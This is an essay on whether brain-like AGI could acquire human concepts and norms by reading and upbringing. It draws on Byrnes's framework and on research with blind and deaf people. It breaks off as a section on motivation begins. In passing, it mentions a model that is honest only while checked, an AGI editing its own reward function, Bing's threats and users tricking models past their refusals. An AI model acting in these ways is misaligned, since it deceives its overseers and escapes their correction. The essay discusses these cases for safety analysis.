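# Whether brain-like AGI could acquire human concepts and norms by reading and upbringing

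## What is brain-like AGI, and what do language models gain from human text?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would learn and reason using the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means a machine that can do what people and societies can do, such as invent a language or a science from nothing, or start a company and run it for years. The idea is closely associated with Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes it from a copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer, a network that imitates the electrical spikes of neurons, and a program that improves by simulated evolution. The machine also need not have human drives or goals. Its engineers write its reward function, the built-in rule that marks events as good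 or bad for the learner, as hunger and pain do in animals.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to converse, reason and behave politely largely by predicting text that people wrote. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would get no such benefit from the same text. Yet children, who learn with brains, pick up language, concepts and manners from the people around them. Whether a brain-like AGI could do the same by reading, watching and having an upbringing depends on how it would learn and on what exactly language models get from text.

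Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks the closest existing system, for safety purposes, is MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by planning with a model it had learned itself. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, developers use this family of methods for games and robotics, and no current AI learns fully continuously. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes's rough guess is that brain-like AGI might arrive in 5 to 25 years, though it could be sooner or later than that. Many AI researchers expect language models to reach general intelligence without switching to a brain-like design. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under *Foom & Doom 2* that if a MuZero-like approach does become dominant, its builders will probably use a language model as one component. Byrnes's argument concerns systems built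 without one.

### How the learner would work

Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning, in a loose sense of the term. He explains the term in the introduction to his *Valence* series (2023) with an example about a ball. Someone who goes to a toy shop for a ball expects to be able to buy one there, so that person has a world model, a store of concepts and predictions about how things are and what follows from what. If the ball lands without bouncing, the person updates the model and doesn't expect a bounce next time. Someone who wants a bouncy ball will use the model to choose a different one. If the ball lands on the person's foot and hurts, dropping it again will seem like a bad idea.

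That story involves two kinds of learning. The missing bounce corrects a prediction, and would do so even if nobody minded, while the pain corrects an evaluation. Much of the disagreement about what a machine could gain from an upbringing is about how far learning to predict can substitute for learning to evaluate.

A learner with a world model also needs a way to choose actions. Suppose a person thinks "I could open the window." Sometimes the person then gets up and opens it, and sometimes the thought goes away. Byrnes holds that one signal in the brain decides which happens. He calls this signal valence, which is roughly how attractive or aversive a thought is to the person thinking it.

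1. A planner puts together a thought, using the concepts and predictions in the world model. The thought may be a plan, a memory or an idle fancy.
2. A value function scores it. This is a learned estimate of how good or bad the thought's prospects are, and it draws on the learner's history of reward.
3. If the resulting valence is positive, the thought stays, calls up further thoughts, and sends out any motor commands it contains. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and fishes, partly at random, for another.
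4. Something happens, and the reward function responds. Where the outcome was better or worse than the estimate, the value function shifts towards the outcome.

Byrnes compares the third step to how a bacterium finds food. The bacterium swims straight ahead while things are improving and tumbles in a random new direction when they are not. He suspects that human valence evolved from a similar control signal in a tiny worm-like ancestor.

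Valence combines two components that engineers usually keep separate. One comes directly from innate drives, the sources of reward that are present from the start. Pain, for example, makes a thought aversive without any learning. The other comes from anticipating outcomes. The thought of walking to the shop for sweets can be attractive even if the walk itself is not enjoyable, because the thought includes the sweets. Valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions, so "I will keep my New Year's resolution" and "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" may have opposite valences even when they describe the same trip. A learner's behaviour therefore depends on which concepts it has for describing its options, and in this respect at least, an education in human concepts could affect what it does.

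Byrnes says it should sound nearly tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does a dreary chore, some aspect of it must have appealed to them, even if only the prospect of getting it over with. No observation of behaviour could count against the claim when it is stated that way. The empirical claim is that a single brain signal with these powers exists, and Byrnes accepts that a critic may reasonably doubt that.

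The fourth step never stops, because a brain-like AGI has no training period after which its makers freeze it and deploy it. A mistaken evaluation therefore normally lasts only until the learner acts on it and finds out it was wrong. *Foom & Doom 2* describes two exceptions. Some acts, such as editing one's own reward function, are irreversible, so the correction comes too late. And some people deliberately avoid an experience, such as taking an addictive drug, so that they never learn how rewarding it would be. Outside those cases, anything an upbringing instilled would have to survive years of later reward, and it might well fade if the reward function didn't support it.

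### The learning and steering subsystems

According to Byrnes, reward in animals comes from a rather small part of the brain. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online introduction to brain-like AGI (last revised in January 2026), sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. Those that do form the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It is mainly the cortex, together with regions such as the hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and its outputs early in life are useless noise. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. The genome supplies its rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or starting to reward the cortex for finding food when food runs short.

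Byrnes says that squirrels and people have a broadly similar cortex but learn different things mostly because the steering differs. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a human's might reward high social standing, though he admits that this example is too simple. Similarly, the same learning algorithm will get very good at chess or Go, depending on which game supplies its reward.

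The steering subsystem has no direct access to what the cortex has learned, and it contains nothing that represents debt, popularity or soy sauce. Byrnes uses mice to explain why. An expanding dark blob in the upper part of a mouse's field of view often means a swooping bird, and mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such blobs and makes them run. Evolution could not have attached that reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during the animal's life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent birds, or whether any will. The brainstem therefore needs its own visual system, which is cruder but ready from birth.

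An engineer who wanted to reward kindness would have the same problem. The reward function is code that exists before the learner has any concepts, and "kindness" will be an unlabelled pattern in a world model that the learner hasn't formed yet.

Brains evidently solve this problem somehow, since people feel shame in front of respected colleagues even though no gene encodes "colleague". Byrnes proposes that they use perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, each of which takes cortical activity as input and learns to predict one steering signal. *Asterisk* illustrates this with laughter. The innate rule may be something like "laugh at slight signs of danger when there is no serious threat", which in a baby covers tickling and peekaboo. As the child's world model grows, the laughter predictor learns to link more abstract situations to the same response, until an awkward remark at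 dinner can trigger laughter. The innate rule stays the same but now gets its input from learned concepts.

*Asterisk*'s writer, an AI researcher who finds the theory persuasive, says its details are far from validated. The essay cites a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if those regions hold many special-purpose rules and the cortex is a general learner. But the evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show how much structure the cortex starts with. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think it starts with a good deal, in the form of evolved modules for particular kinds of thinking, and Byrnes lists them as likely opponents.

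If they are right, a faithful copy of the brain's learning methods would have to include those modules, and an engineer who left them out might build a machine that is worse at learning about human affairs. The definition of brain-like AGI can tolerate some error about anatomy, as long as the learner builds its world model largely from experience and its values trace back to reward. Engineers would also have to copy some of the steering subsystem to get an intelligent machine at all. Byrnes suggests a curiosity drive, at least early on, and possibly a drive to attend to human speech and activity. He does not think that intelligence requires social drives, the innate concern with other people's feelings and opinions.

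### From predicting a letter to writing it

A language model begins as a huge array of random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of building it, developers run it over a very large collection of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the one that did come next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model predicts very well.

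To make the model write, developers run the same prediction, pick a piece according to the probabilities, append it to the text and repeat. If the model has learned that an "a" comes next in some context, it outputs an "a" in that context, with no separate stage at which it decides what to do with its knowledge of how people write. This kind of training is imitative learning, in which a prediction of what a person would do or say directly becomes the system's own output. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" because he thinks that familiarity with chatbots has hidden how odd it is.

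The oddness is easier to see in a base model, which has had only pretraining. Byrnes imagines asking one to name the largest island in Indonesia. It may reply with more trivia questions and a request to hand in the answer sheets, because a document containing that question might well continue that way. The model is extending a text, and developers later bring out the habit of answering people helpfully.

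A brain has no equivalent shortcut. When a woman listens to her friend, her brain predicts sounds, but when she speaks, it sends commands to her larynx and mouth. No simple rule converts between the predicted sounds and the muscle commands. Byrnes points to an example from Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who show a frame from a film and ask what actions it contains. The frame doesn't include the muscle commands behind those actions. A language model doesn't have this problem because its observations and its actions are both text.

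People constantly imitate one another. Byrnes claims that they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always traces back to reward. The motive can be practical, as when a man who wants an apple sees somebody take one from a cabinet and goes to the same cabinet. It can also be social, as when a teenager takes up skateboarding because the admired children at school have. If the teenager had despised the skateboarders, seeing them skateboard would have made the teenager less likely to start. Pretraining has no counterpart to these motives. It raises the probability of whatever the text contains, and if a model treats admired and despised writers differently, that is because the text around them also differs.

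Songbirds show what copying through reward can involve. According to *Asterisk*, a young bird listens to an older tutor and memorises the song. It then practises thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether each note is closer to the memorised version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate rather than practising, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So besides hearing the song, the bird needs an innate interest in matching it, a way to compare its own sound with the memory, and a lot of trial and error. This supports Byrnes, at least for one skill in one group of animals.

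One reader of *Foom & Doom 2* doubted that this holds for everything children pick up, drawing on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's work on "cognitive gadgets", ways of thinking that people acquire from their culture. The reader argued that infants seem to learn from their surroundings, without any reward, that objects still exist when out of sight, and that they might absorb kindness the same way. Byrnes answered with a study of newly hatched chicks that behaved as if hidden objects persisted, although they had met no other animal and had seen nothing that would have taught them so. He also made a point that seems more important, that object permanence is a belief, while his claim about wanting concerned conduct. Dishonesty occurs to people in every culture, so never having thought of it can't explain why people are honest.

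The reader mostly conceded but still wondered whether early imitation might shape later social drives, a question that seems fair to leave open for now. In Byrnes's theory, the world model learns from prediction errors, so beliefs can enter it without reward. The claim that all human imitation traces back to reward is much stronger, and the examples of birdsong and a teenager's skateboarding do not establish it. His contrast with language models requires only the narrower claim that a brain can predict what somebody will say without feeling any pull to say it.

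Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, has argued that language models are predictors, not imitators. Byrnes replies that this treats machine prediction like human prediction, in which a person can expect something and separately decide what to do about it. He grants that a model may extend human patterns in ways no human would. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot made death threats, and users can still trick models into giving answers they would normally refuse to give. Much of the training text is also fiction or raw data, so a model that imitated it perfectly would still not behave exactly like a person.

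### How much does pretraining supply?

When a present-day language model produces something skilful, Byrnes attributes it 99% to the fact that a human would have produced it in similar circumstances, and 1% to later training. He supports this with an example, which he describes as somewhat made up, of a model's chance of getting a difficult mathematical proof right at each stage of its development. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ at random initialization and 0.1% after pretraining. Training on feedback, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, raises it to 1%, and training on checkable tasks, which rewards answers that a program can confirm, raises it to 30%.

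We can compare the stages by counting how many times each one doubles the chance of success. Each doubling is one bit, so the number of bits a stage supplies is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies that chance. Pretraining multiplies it by 10⁴⁷.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
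| Training on feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Training on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining therefore supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. This is less than the 99% Byrnes states, but the difference hardly matters because he invented the inputs. With the same later stages, a share of 99% would need a starting chance of about 10⁻²⁴⁸. An untrained network's chance is far lower than that. If it chooses among 50,000 pieces of text more or less evenly, its chance of producing one particular proof 500 pieces long is about 1 in 10²³⁵⁰. A proof can be worded in many ways, but nowhere near enough to raise the chance to 10⁻²⁴⁸. With a realistic starting chance, pretraining's share would be well above 99%.

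The measure captures something real, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a success that occurs. At a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰, a model making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have succeeded. At 0.1%, a thousand attempts yield about one correct proof, which reward can then strengthen. This is what Byrnes means when he describes later training as favouring some of the patterns that pretraining produced over others. He adds that later training changes the model's weights comparatively little, and that training on feedback often includes a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. In a brain-like AGI, by contrast, reward would have to build the learner's whole pattern of behaviour from nothing.

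But pretraining's percentage is high partly because the measure counts every bit equally, whether it goes toward spelling or toward finding the key lemma. Most gibberish fails as a proof because it isn't even readable text, so a large part of those 156 bits goes toward spelling, grammar and notation. Longer answers raise pretraining's share further, even if they contain no more mathematics. The measure is also a poor guide to usefulness. The last eight bits turn a model that fails 999 times in 1,000 into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time, which may be what makes it useful to a mathematician. This is also a single invented case, and the balance may differ for other tasks and for newer models, whose training includes a growing share of reinforcement learning.

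For a question about norms, the most important thing the bit count leaves out is motive. Suppose pretraining left a model equally likely to be honest all the time or only while someone is checking. Making it almost certain to do one or the other would take about one bit. A training stage that supplied 1% of the bits behind a proof could therefore determine the character of the model that wrote it. Byrnes does believe that language models behave decently mainly because of human text, but he argues for that separately. People who behave nicely in text seldom turn out to be plotting betrayal, and a model that reproduces the nice behavior tends to reproduce what follows it too. That is a claim about what human writing contains, so counting the bits behind a mathematical proof can't support or refute it.

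### Concepts, norms and motives

Byrnes's argument allows that a brain-like AGI could read every book ever printed and learn from all of them. A language model learns to predict the sentences in its training text, and thereby learns to say them. A brain-like AGI would instead add each sentence to its world model as one more fact about what people write. Whether that is a serious loss depends on what one hoped the reading would provide.

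Having the concept of a promise, knowing the norm of keeping promises, and being motivated by that norm are three different things. A system with the concept can tell a promise from a forecast or a threat, and can recognise one in an unfamiliar situation where nobody uses the word. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and enforces by approval or disapproval. A system that knows the norm can say who would be angry about a broken promise, which excuses they would accept, and how the rules differ between a business deal and a child's birthday party. A system motivated by the norm finds the thought of breaking a promise aversive in itself, even when nobody would find out.

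People often understand a concept and know the rules attached to it without feeling bound by them. An anthropologist can know a village's marriage rules in detail and feel no obligation to follow them, and a confidence trickster has to understand promises better than most of us do. This distinction can be harder to see in a language model. When it continues the words of a scrupulous person, its output shows the concept, the rule and the commitment to following it all together, so an observer has trouble telling which of them the model has in any deeper sense.

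In Byrnes's brain-like learner, knowing a concept or norm is separate from being moved by it. The world model learns concepts and norms by predicting, while being moved depends on valence, which in turn depends on reward. Even perfect knowledge of feelings would be part of the world model, because the world model can represent valence as one more thing to predict. Byrnes gives the example of someone who imagines a situation and says "I would be so incredibly angry!" while their pulse barely rises. They are imagining rage but feel only slight anger. A brain-like AGI might likewise predict, correctly and in detail, how ashamed a person would be of breaking a promise, yet have no aversion to the thought of breaking one itself.

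## Could a brain-like learner acquire human concepts by reading and watching?

To predict how ashamed someone would be of breaking a promise, a learner needs some grasp of what a promise is, which it can acquire without any reward. Suppose it watches a film in which a man tells his neighbour he will feed her cat while she is away, and then forgets. The learner has to predict what she will say when she gets home. The man's exact wording won't help much, because he could have said "leave it to me" or "of course", or just nodded and taken the key. In each case, she would tend to rely on him, be angry if he let her down, and expect an apology or a good excuse. A learner can predict all of this by storing the single fact that the man has committed himself. It also has to distinguish commitments from forecasts, because people don't demand an apology from someone who wrongly predicted rain.

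Similarly, a learner that takes "fair" to mean equal slices of cake will expect complaints whenever the slices differ, and will be wrong when the child with the big slice baked the cake or went without yesterday. Such errors push it towards the concept people use. This argument is about efficiency, so it doesn't guarantee that every learner will find the efficient description.

Language models are the best evidence that some learners acquire human concepts by reading, since after pretraining they can recognise a promise in a story that never uses the word. A brain-like AGI would not go directly from predicting a sentence to saying it, as language models do, but they must already have the concept before that step.

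Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AGI that had seen plenty of human language would certainly have the concept "human flourishing", since it would need the concept to understand what people mean by the words. He expects the concept to be a rather loose bundle of associations. He also worries about a learner that gets its knowledge of life from video, because it would have to learn to treat the real world as real and YouTube as not, which might take some training in a robot body. Written fiction raises the same problem, since a fairy tale about a princess who must keep her word to a frog could correctly teach a learner that promises matter while also misleading it about what frogs can do.

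That leaves open how much reading and watching the learner would need, and which concepts it would get wrong. People who learned about the world without one of the usual sources of information provide some evidence.

### What people born blind know about appearance

Experiments have mostly contradicted John Locke's view that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Locke thought someone blind from birth might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that yellow was a texture. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) had 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people judge how similar in meaning the verbs were in 2,041 pairs, including verbs of seeing and of giving off light. Both groups knew that staring is longer and more intense than peeking, and that a flash is brighter and less steady than a glow.

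Blind people might know such things only because they remember what sighted people have told them. To test this, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*) gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people can put each feature into words, using a score that rises when they use few words and agree on them. The other columns below are correlations, where 1 means identical sorting and 0 means no relation.

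| Feature | Ease of putting into words | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people find by far the easiest feature to describe. If blind people relied mainly on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird. The mistakes fit this explanation. When sorting by skin, only the sighted participants put the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig in their own group, which you couldn't work out from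 knowing that all four are mammals.

Colour is a cleaner test of what language can teach than shape or texture, because nobody can perceive colour by touch. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes shape and size as "remappable", meaning that people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them through another sense, such as touch. The results for colour depend a good deal on what the researchers ask.

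*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later experiment by Kim's group, in which only half of 20 blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while practically all 19 sighted participants did. The researchers also asked both groups to imagine an island with unknown objects on it, such as a green gem that the islanders use for power, and to judge how likely the next gem was to be green. Both groups expected natural objects to share a colour, and also manufactured objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs. They were less confident about things like books. When the researchers asked why an object with a functional colour has that colour, about half of each group said it was a cultural convention. The blind participants knew about this social practice without ever having seen the colours it involves.

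In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) investigated where such knowledge might come from by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy-tale book more colours than an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. In both groups, the estimates closely followed separate ratings of how much having many colours would help each object do its job. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are meant for children, and that colours grab a child's attention. This person inferred the book's appearance from what its maker wanted, and a learner of norms would need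 the same kind of reasoning.

The researchers put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that had learned from text alone. Its estimates correlated with those of individuals in either group at about 0.5 on average. It had picked up how sighted people talk as well as what they know. Its explanation of its answer about manuals began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen anything.

### Nicaraguan signers and false belief

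Many of the concepts behind norms concern other people's minds. Suppose a man has his neighbour's key and fails to do what he promised while she is away. He made a mistake if he thought she was leaving next week, but he broke his word if he knew the date and couldn't be bothered. To predict how angry she will be, or to tell a lie from an error, a learner has to understand that people can believe false things and act on them.

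Hearing children generally pass tests of this by age four or five. It is hard to tell how much they owe to language, because they learn to talk in the same years as they learn everything else. Researchers have been able to study the role of language separately among deaf people in Nicaragua. The country's first school for deaf children opened in the 1970s, and its pupils, who had no common language, made up a simple system of signs. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s and 1990s developed it into a full language.

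*Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) tested adults from the first group and younger signers from the later one. In the picture story, two boys put a toy under a bed, one of them leaves, and the other moves the toy. Participants chose between two final pictures, which showed the returning boy looking in either the old place or the new one. According to *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011), only people who used signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", chose correctly, and all of them were in the younger group. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs from the younger ones, and they passed too.

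It's striking that the older signers failed at first, since they were adults with decades of social experience. Tager-Flusberg regards the study as conclusive evidence that language helps to cause false-belief understanding, which seems a little strong. The older signers learned new words by mixing with more fluent people, so they presumably also had more and better conversations about what people think. Either the words or the conversations could have helped them improve. The distinction hardly matters for a machine that would get both from books and films.

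The evidence suggests that watching people may not be enough without any language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports on four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a spoken or signed language. These "homesigners" communicate with their hearing families through gestures they have invented, and they have ordinary social lives. In one test, each participant saw plates holding one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and found out that those cookies were fake. Then a newcomer arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. A second test used a matchbox with a key inside. The homesigners could tell what another person could see from across a table, but none of the four passed either test of false belief. They consistently predicted that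 the newcomer would act on what they themselves had just found out.

Four people is a very small group, and the comparison groups also struggled. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, only four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. They had spoken Spanish all their lives and surely knew that people can be wrong, so the tests must also measure something else. If a homesigner's chance of passing the cookie test were also one half, all four would fail about one time in sixteen. A follow-up, *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018), again found only a limited understanding of false belief in adult homesigners.

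It is also unclear what the failures mean, because toddlers who give the wrong answer aloud often look towards the right place, which suggests that they already have some grasp of the other person's belief. In Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency*, Jennie Pyers gives her own view that an implicit understanding develops early and that people need advanced language to use it productively. If she is right, language doesn't create the concept, but people need language to make much use of it, at least for the deliberate predictions that the tests require.

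All this counts against the more optimistic reading of the film about the cat. The homesigners had human brains, a strong interest in other people and at least 26 years of watching them, and that apparently wasn't enough. A silent film can show a man looking under a bed, but the learner gets no direct evidence that he looked there because of what he thought until someone says "he thinks it's still there." Because films have dialogue and novels report thoughts on nearly every page, a brain-like AGI would have this problem only if its engineers raised it on silent footage.

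### How much language does it take?

A child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by about age thirteen. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is over 100,000 times as many words as the child hears. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to read that much.

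Researchers who enter BabyLM, a yearly competition, train language models on either 10 million or 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child encounters. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel's GPT-BERT, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, won the 2024 round. On the main grammar test, which presents a correct and an incorrect sentence, it scored the correct one higher about 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and about 86% after 100 million. It did much worse on a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people, getting about 55% and 58% respectively, where guessing would get 50%.

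A language model trained on only as many words as a child encounters can learn a good deal of grammar but, with present methods, very little about the world. Children learn more, and one reason may be that they encounter words together with the things the words refer to.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much language a neural network could learn from what one child saw and heard. Their data was 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, around 1% of his waking life over that period. The network turns each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar when the frame and the words occurred together, and less similar when they didn't. If people tend to say "ball" when a ball is in view,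 the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar lists. The network learned many of the child's everyday words this way and could apply them to pictures that weren't in its training data. It had no special machinery for language. Anna Mao notes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that it also made mistakes and had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes.

A brain-like AGI couldn't learn in quite this way, because the network went through the same shuffled recordings hundreds of times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead ran through the recordings once, in the order the child had lived them. Their system, BabyCL, keeps some earlier material in memory and rehearses it as new material comes in. It beat other single-pass methods and came much closer to the results of repeated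 training, though it didn't equal them.

The machine studies also bear on Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby's view that the mind starts with a good deal of structure. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a system that picks out the objects in a scene and follows them from frame to frame before matching them with words. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong and colleagues' network on a 15-way choice test. A built-in assumption that the world contains objects evidently helps, but a network can learn a fair amount without one.

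These studies concern words for things that a camera can see. For concepts such as a promise, which no video frame shows, the argument rests on language models, which needed vastly more text than any child gets. This would be more worrying if a brain-like AGI had to learn from as little data as a child does, but there is no obvious reason why it should. It could read far more than any person and watch video as well. If its learning methods were as good as a child's, it would need only a small part of the data available to it.

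### A reinforcement learner that reads

Text could still be useless to a learner of this type if prediction and reward didn't work well together. Dynalang, from Jessy Lin and colleagues' *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), is a small-scale test of that. It is a model-based reinforcement learner that predicts what it will see, what it will read and how much reward will follow, and it chooses actions by imagining their results. It receives text one fragment at a time, alongside images. In one game, a written manual explains which character is the enemy and which one carries a message, and Dynalang learned to use the manual to choose its moves. It learned the game better after training on text alone, including a large collection of simple short stories, with no game or reward.

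The stories had evidently put something useful into its world model, although nobody had rewarded it for reading them. Dynalang also has the separation that Byrnes describes between predicting words and saying them. It could predict text from the beginning, but to get it to answer questions, the researchers had to add words to its possible actions and reward it for correct answers.

Dynalang's concepts are limited: it can tell from a manual which character to avoid, which is far from knowing what is fair. Dynalang shows that the parts can work together, but the case that a much larger learner of this type would learn what is fair still depends on what language models have learned through prediction.

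### Does a learner need feelings of its own?

Some philosophers and psychologists would say that all this misses what matters about a concept, which is its link to experience. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces this idea back to Aristotle, who held that nobody can think without mental images. Modern versions say people understand a word partly by reactivating the experiences that go with it. If so, a machine that has never been humiliated can't really understand "humiliation", which matters because many norms exist to stop people from humiliating each other.

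People born blind can understand a good deal about colour, which is evidence against the idea that understanding a concept requires first-hand experience. But they have bodies and feel pain and embarrassment, so the colour experiments can't show that a learner without those feelings would understand them. Their knowledge of colour was also incomplete. A learner might understand grief the way some of Kim's participants understood the colour of bananas, with a sound general theory but some surprising gaps.

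Whether a brain-like learner could acquire a human concept by reading and watching depends on what the concept is needed for. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* describes ordinary people's understanding of emotion as an intuitive theory, a set of beliefs about what causes each feeling and what the feeling leads to. For example, the woman with the cat is angry because she trusted her neighbour and he let her down, and she probably won't give him her key again. Someone who knows this knows as much about her anger as the norm requires, but may still not know what it is like to be that angry.

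People also write far more about their feelings than about the colour of bananas, because others can see a banana's colour but usually have to be told how someone feels. Diaries, novels and advice columns are full of such descriptions. Language models have learned from this writing without having bodies, and they can predict quite accurately who will resent what.

A brain-like AGI would have one advantage over them, because it could use its own valence as a rough guide to what people mean by wanting and dreading. But this could also mislead it. People often guess how others feel by imagining themselves in the same position, and an AGI with unusual drives that did the same would guess wrong until it learned from its failed predictions. This objection therefore looks fairly weak when applied to learning the concepts that norms depend on, though it is much stronger as a point about motivation.

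### What goes without saying

As the banana example suggests, writers also leave out what they expect everyone to know, so a learner that depends on text may miss the most ordinary facts. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) state in the title of their reply to the animal study that sighted people's language "is not helpful" to blind people learning typical animal colours. But Hauptman and colleagues point out that most blind people do know that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned by being told.

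The written record of norms is rich, even though people rarely state the deepest ones, because it consists mostly of accounts of people breaking them. Norms differ from physical details such as a rhinoceros's skin because breaking a norm gets a reaction. No guidebook tells dinner guests not to read their host's letters, but when a guest reads them, people talk about it, and someone may put it in a novel. Quarrels, gossip, court cases and comedy are all largely about people who broke norms.

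Video can supply some of what text leaves out, such as how close together strangers stand. But a learner can't always tell from video which regularities are norms. Nearly everybody in a lift faces the door, and the footage looks the same whether this is a rule or a convenient habit. To find out, the learner would have to see how other passengers react when someone faces the other way.

When its sources don't cover something, the learner can reason as Kim and colleagues' blind participants did. If it understands privacy, it can work out the rule about letters, and probably one about phones. This won't work for arbitrary details, such as how many minutes late a guest may be in a particular town. A learner that had only read about the town would get some of these wrong, as would a person who had just moved there. Locals can correct these mistakes about local rules, and the learner can make them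 and still understand what a rule, a promise or rudeness is.

### The same predictions from different categories

Two people can use the word "crow" correctly and talk about birds for years without noticing that they group them differently. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagree more about which birds or mammals are alike than about which places are. A preregistered study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, also found that the two groups share a lot of knowledge but differ in the fine detail, most of all for animals. There are also differences among sighted people. Sighted adults in industrial societies judge animals largely by how they look, while experts and people who live closer to nature go more by behaviour and habitat.

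This is harmless with crows. But suppose a learner predicts when people will say "unfair" using a category that is really "conduct that gets complaints". It would be right in most of the cases it met, but wrong about a card player who cheats and is never caught, because nobody complains about him. A novel can describe such a player and make clear that he acted unfairly, and a learner that reads enough such novels will have to replace its category with a better one. In general, if two categories lead to different predictions anywhere in the record, a good enough learner can find out which one people use.

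Two concepts are hardest to tell apart when they agree on every case in the record and differ only on cases outside it. More practice at predicting the recorded cases can't help the learner choose between them. Which one it ends up with depends on what it finds simple or natural, which comes from its design. Children presumably share most of their parents' sense of what is simple or natural, which may be why they often need only a handful of examples. A brain-like AGI would share that sense to the extent that its engineers had copied the parts of the brain responsible, and nobody knows exactly which parts those are.

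If a machine made two exact copies of someone who had made a promise, would both copies have to keep it? No society has had to decide this, so the record contains almost nothing about it except a little philosophy and science fiction. People would disagree too, but they would start from similar ideas of what promises are for. Byrnes raises the same problem for "human flourishing". As an AGI learns more, or considers plans unlike anything that has happened before, the associations that make up the concept may start to conflict with one another. The AGI would then settle somehow on what the concept covers, and under the simple plan Byrnes was considering, its developers would have no control over the result.

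Of the three objections, only this one could damage the concepts that norms depend on, and it would do so in exactly the situations where a powerful AI is most likely to need them. A partial answer is that as long as there are people around, a good predictor has to be able to predict what they will call unfair, even if it groups things differently itself. So its world model will contain the human category, at least as a fact about how people talk. But the AGI might plan with a different category that has matched the human one in every case so far. Engineers who wanted to make it care about fairness would then have to find out which of the two categories they had identified.

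## Does learning what a norm is give a learner any reason to follow it?

Suppose a brain-like AGI has read enough to understand "fair" exactly as people do, and can tell what would be unfair in situations nobody has written about. Byrnes thinks this alone gives it no motive to be fair. His example in *Foom & Doom 2* is Ahmed, a man queuing for ice cream.

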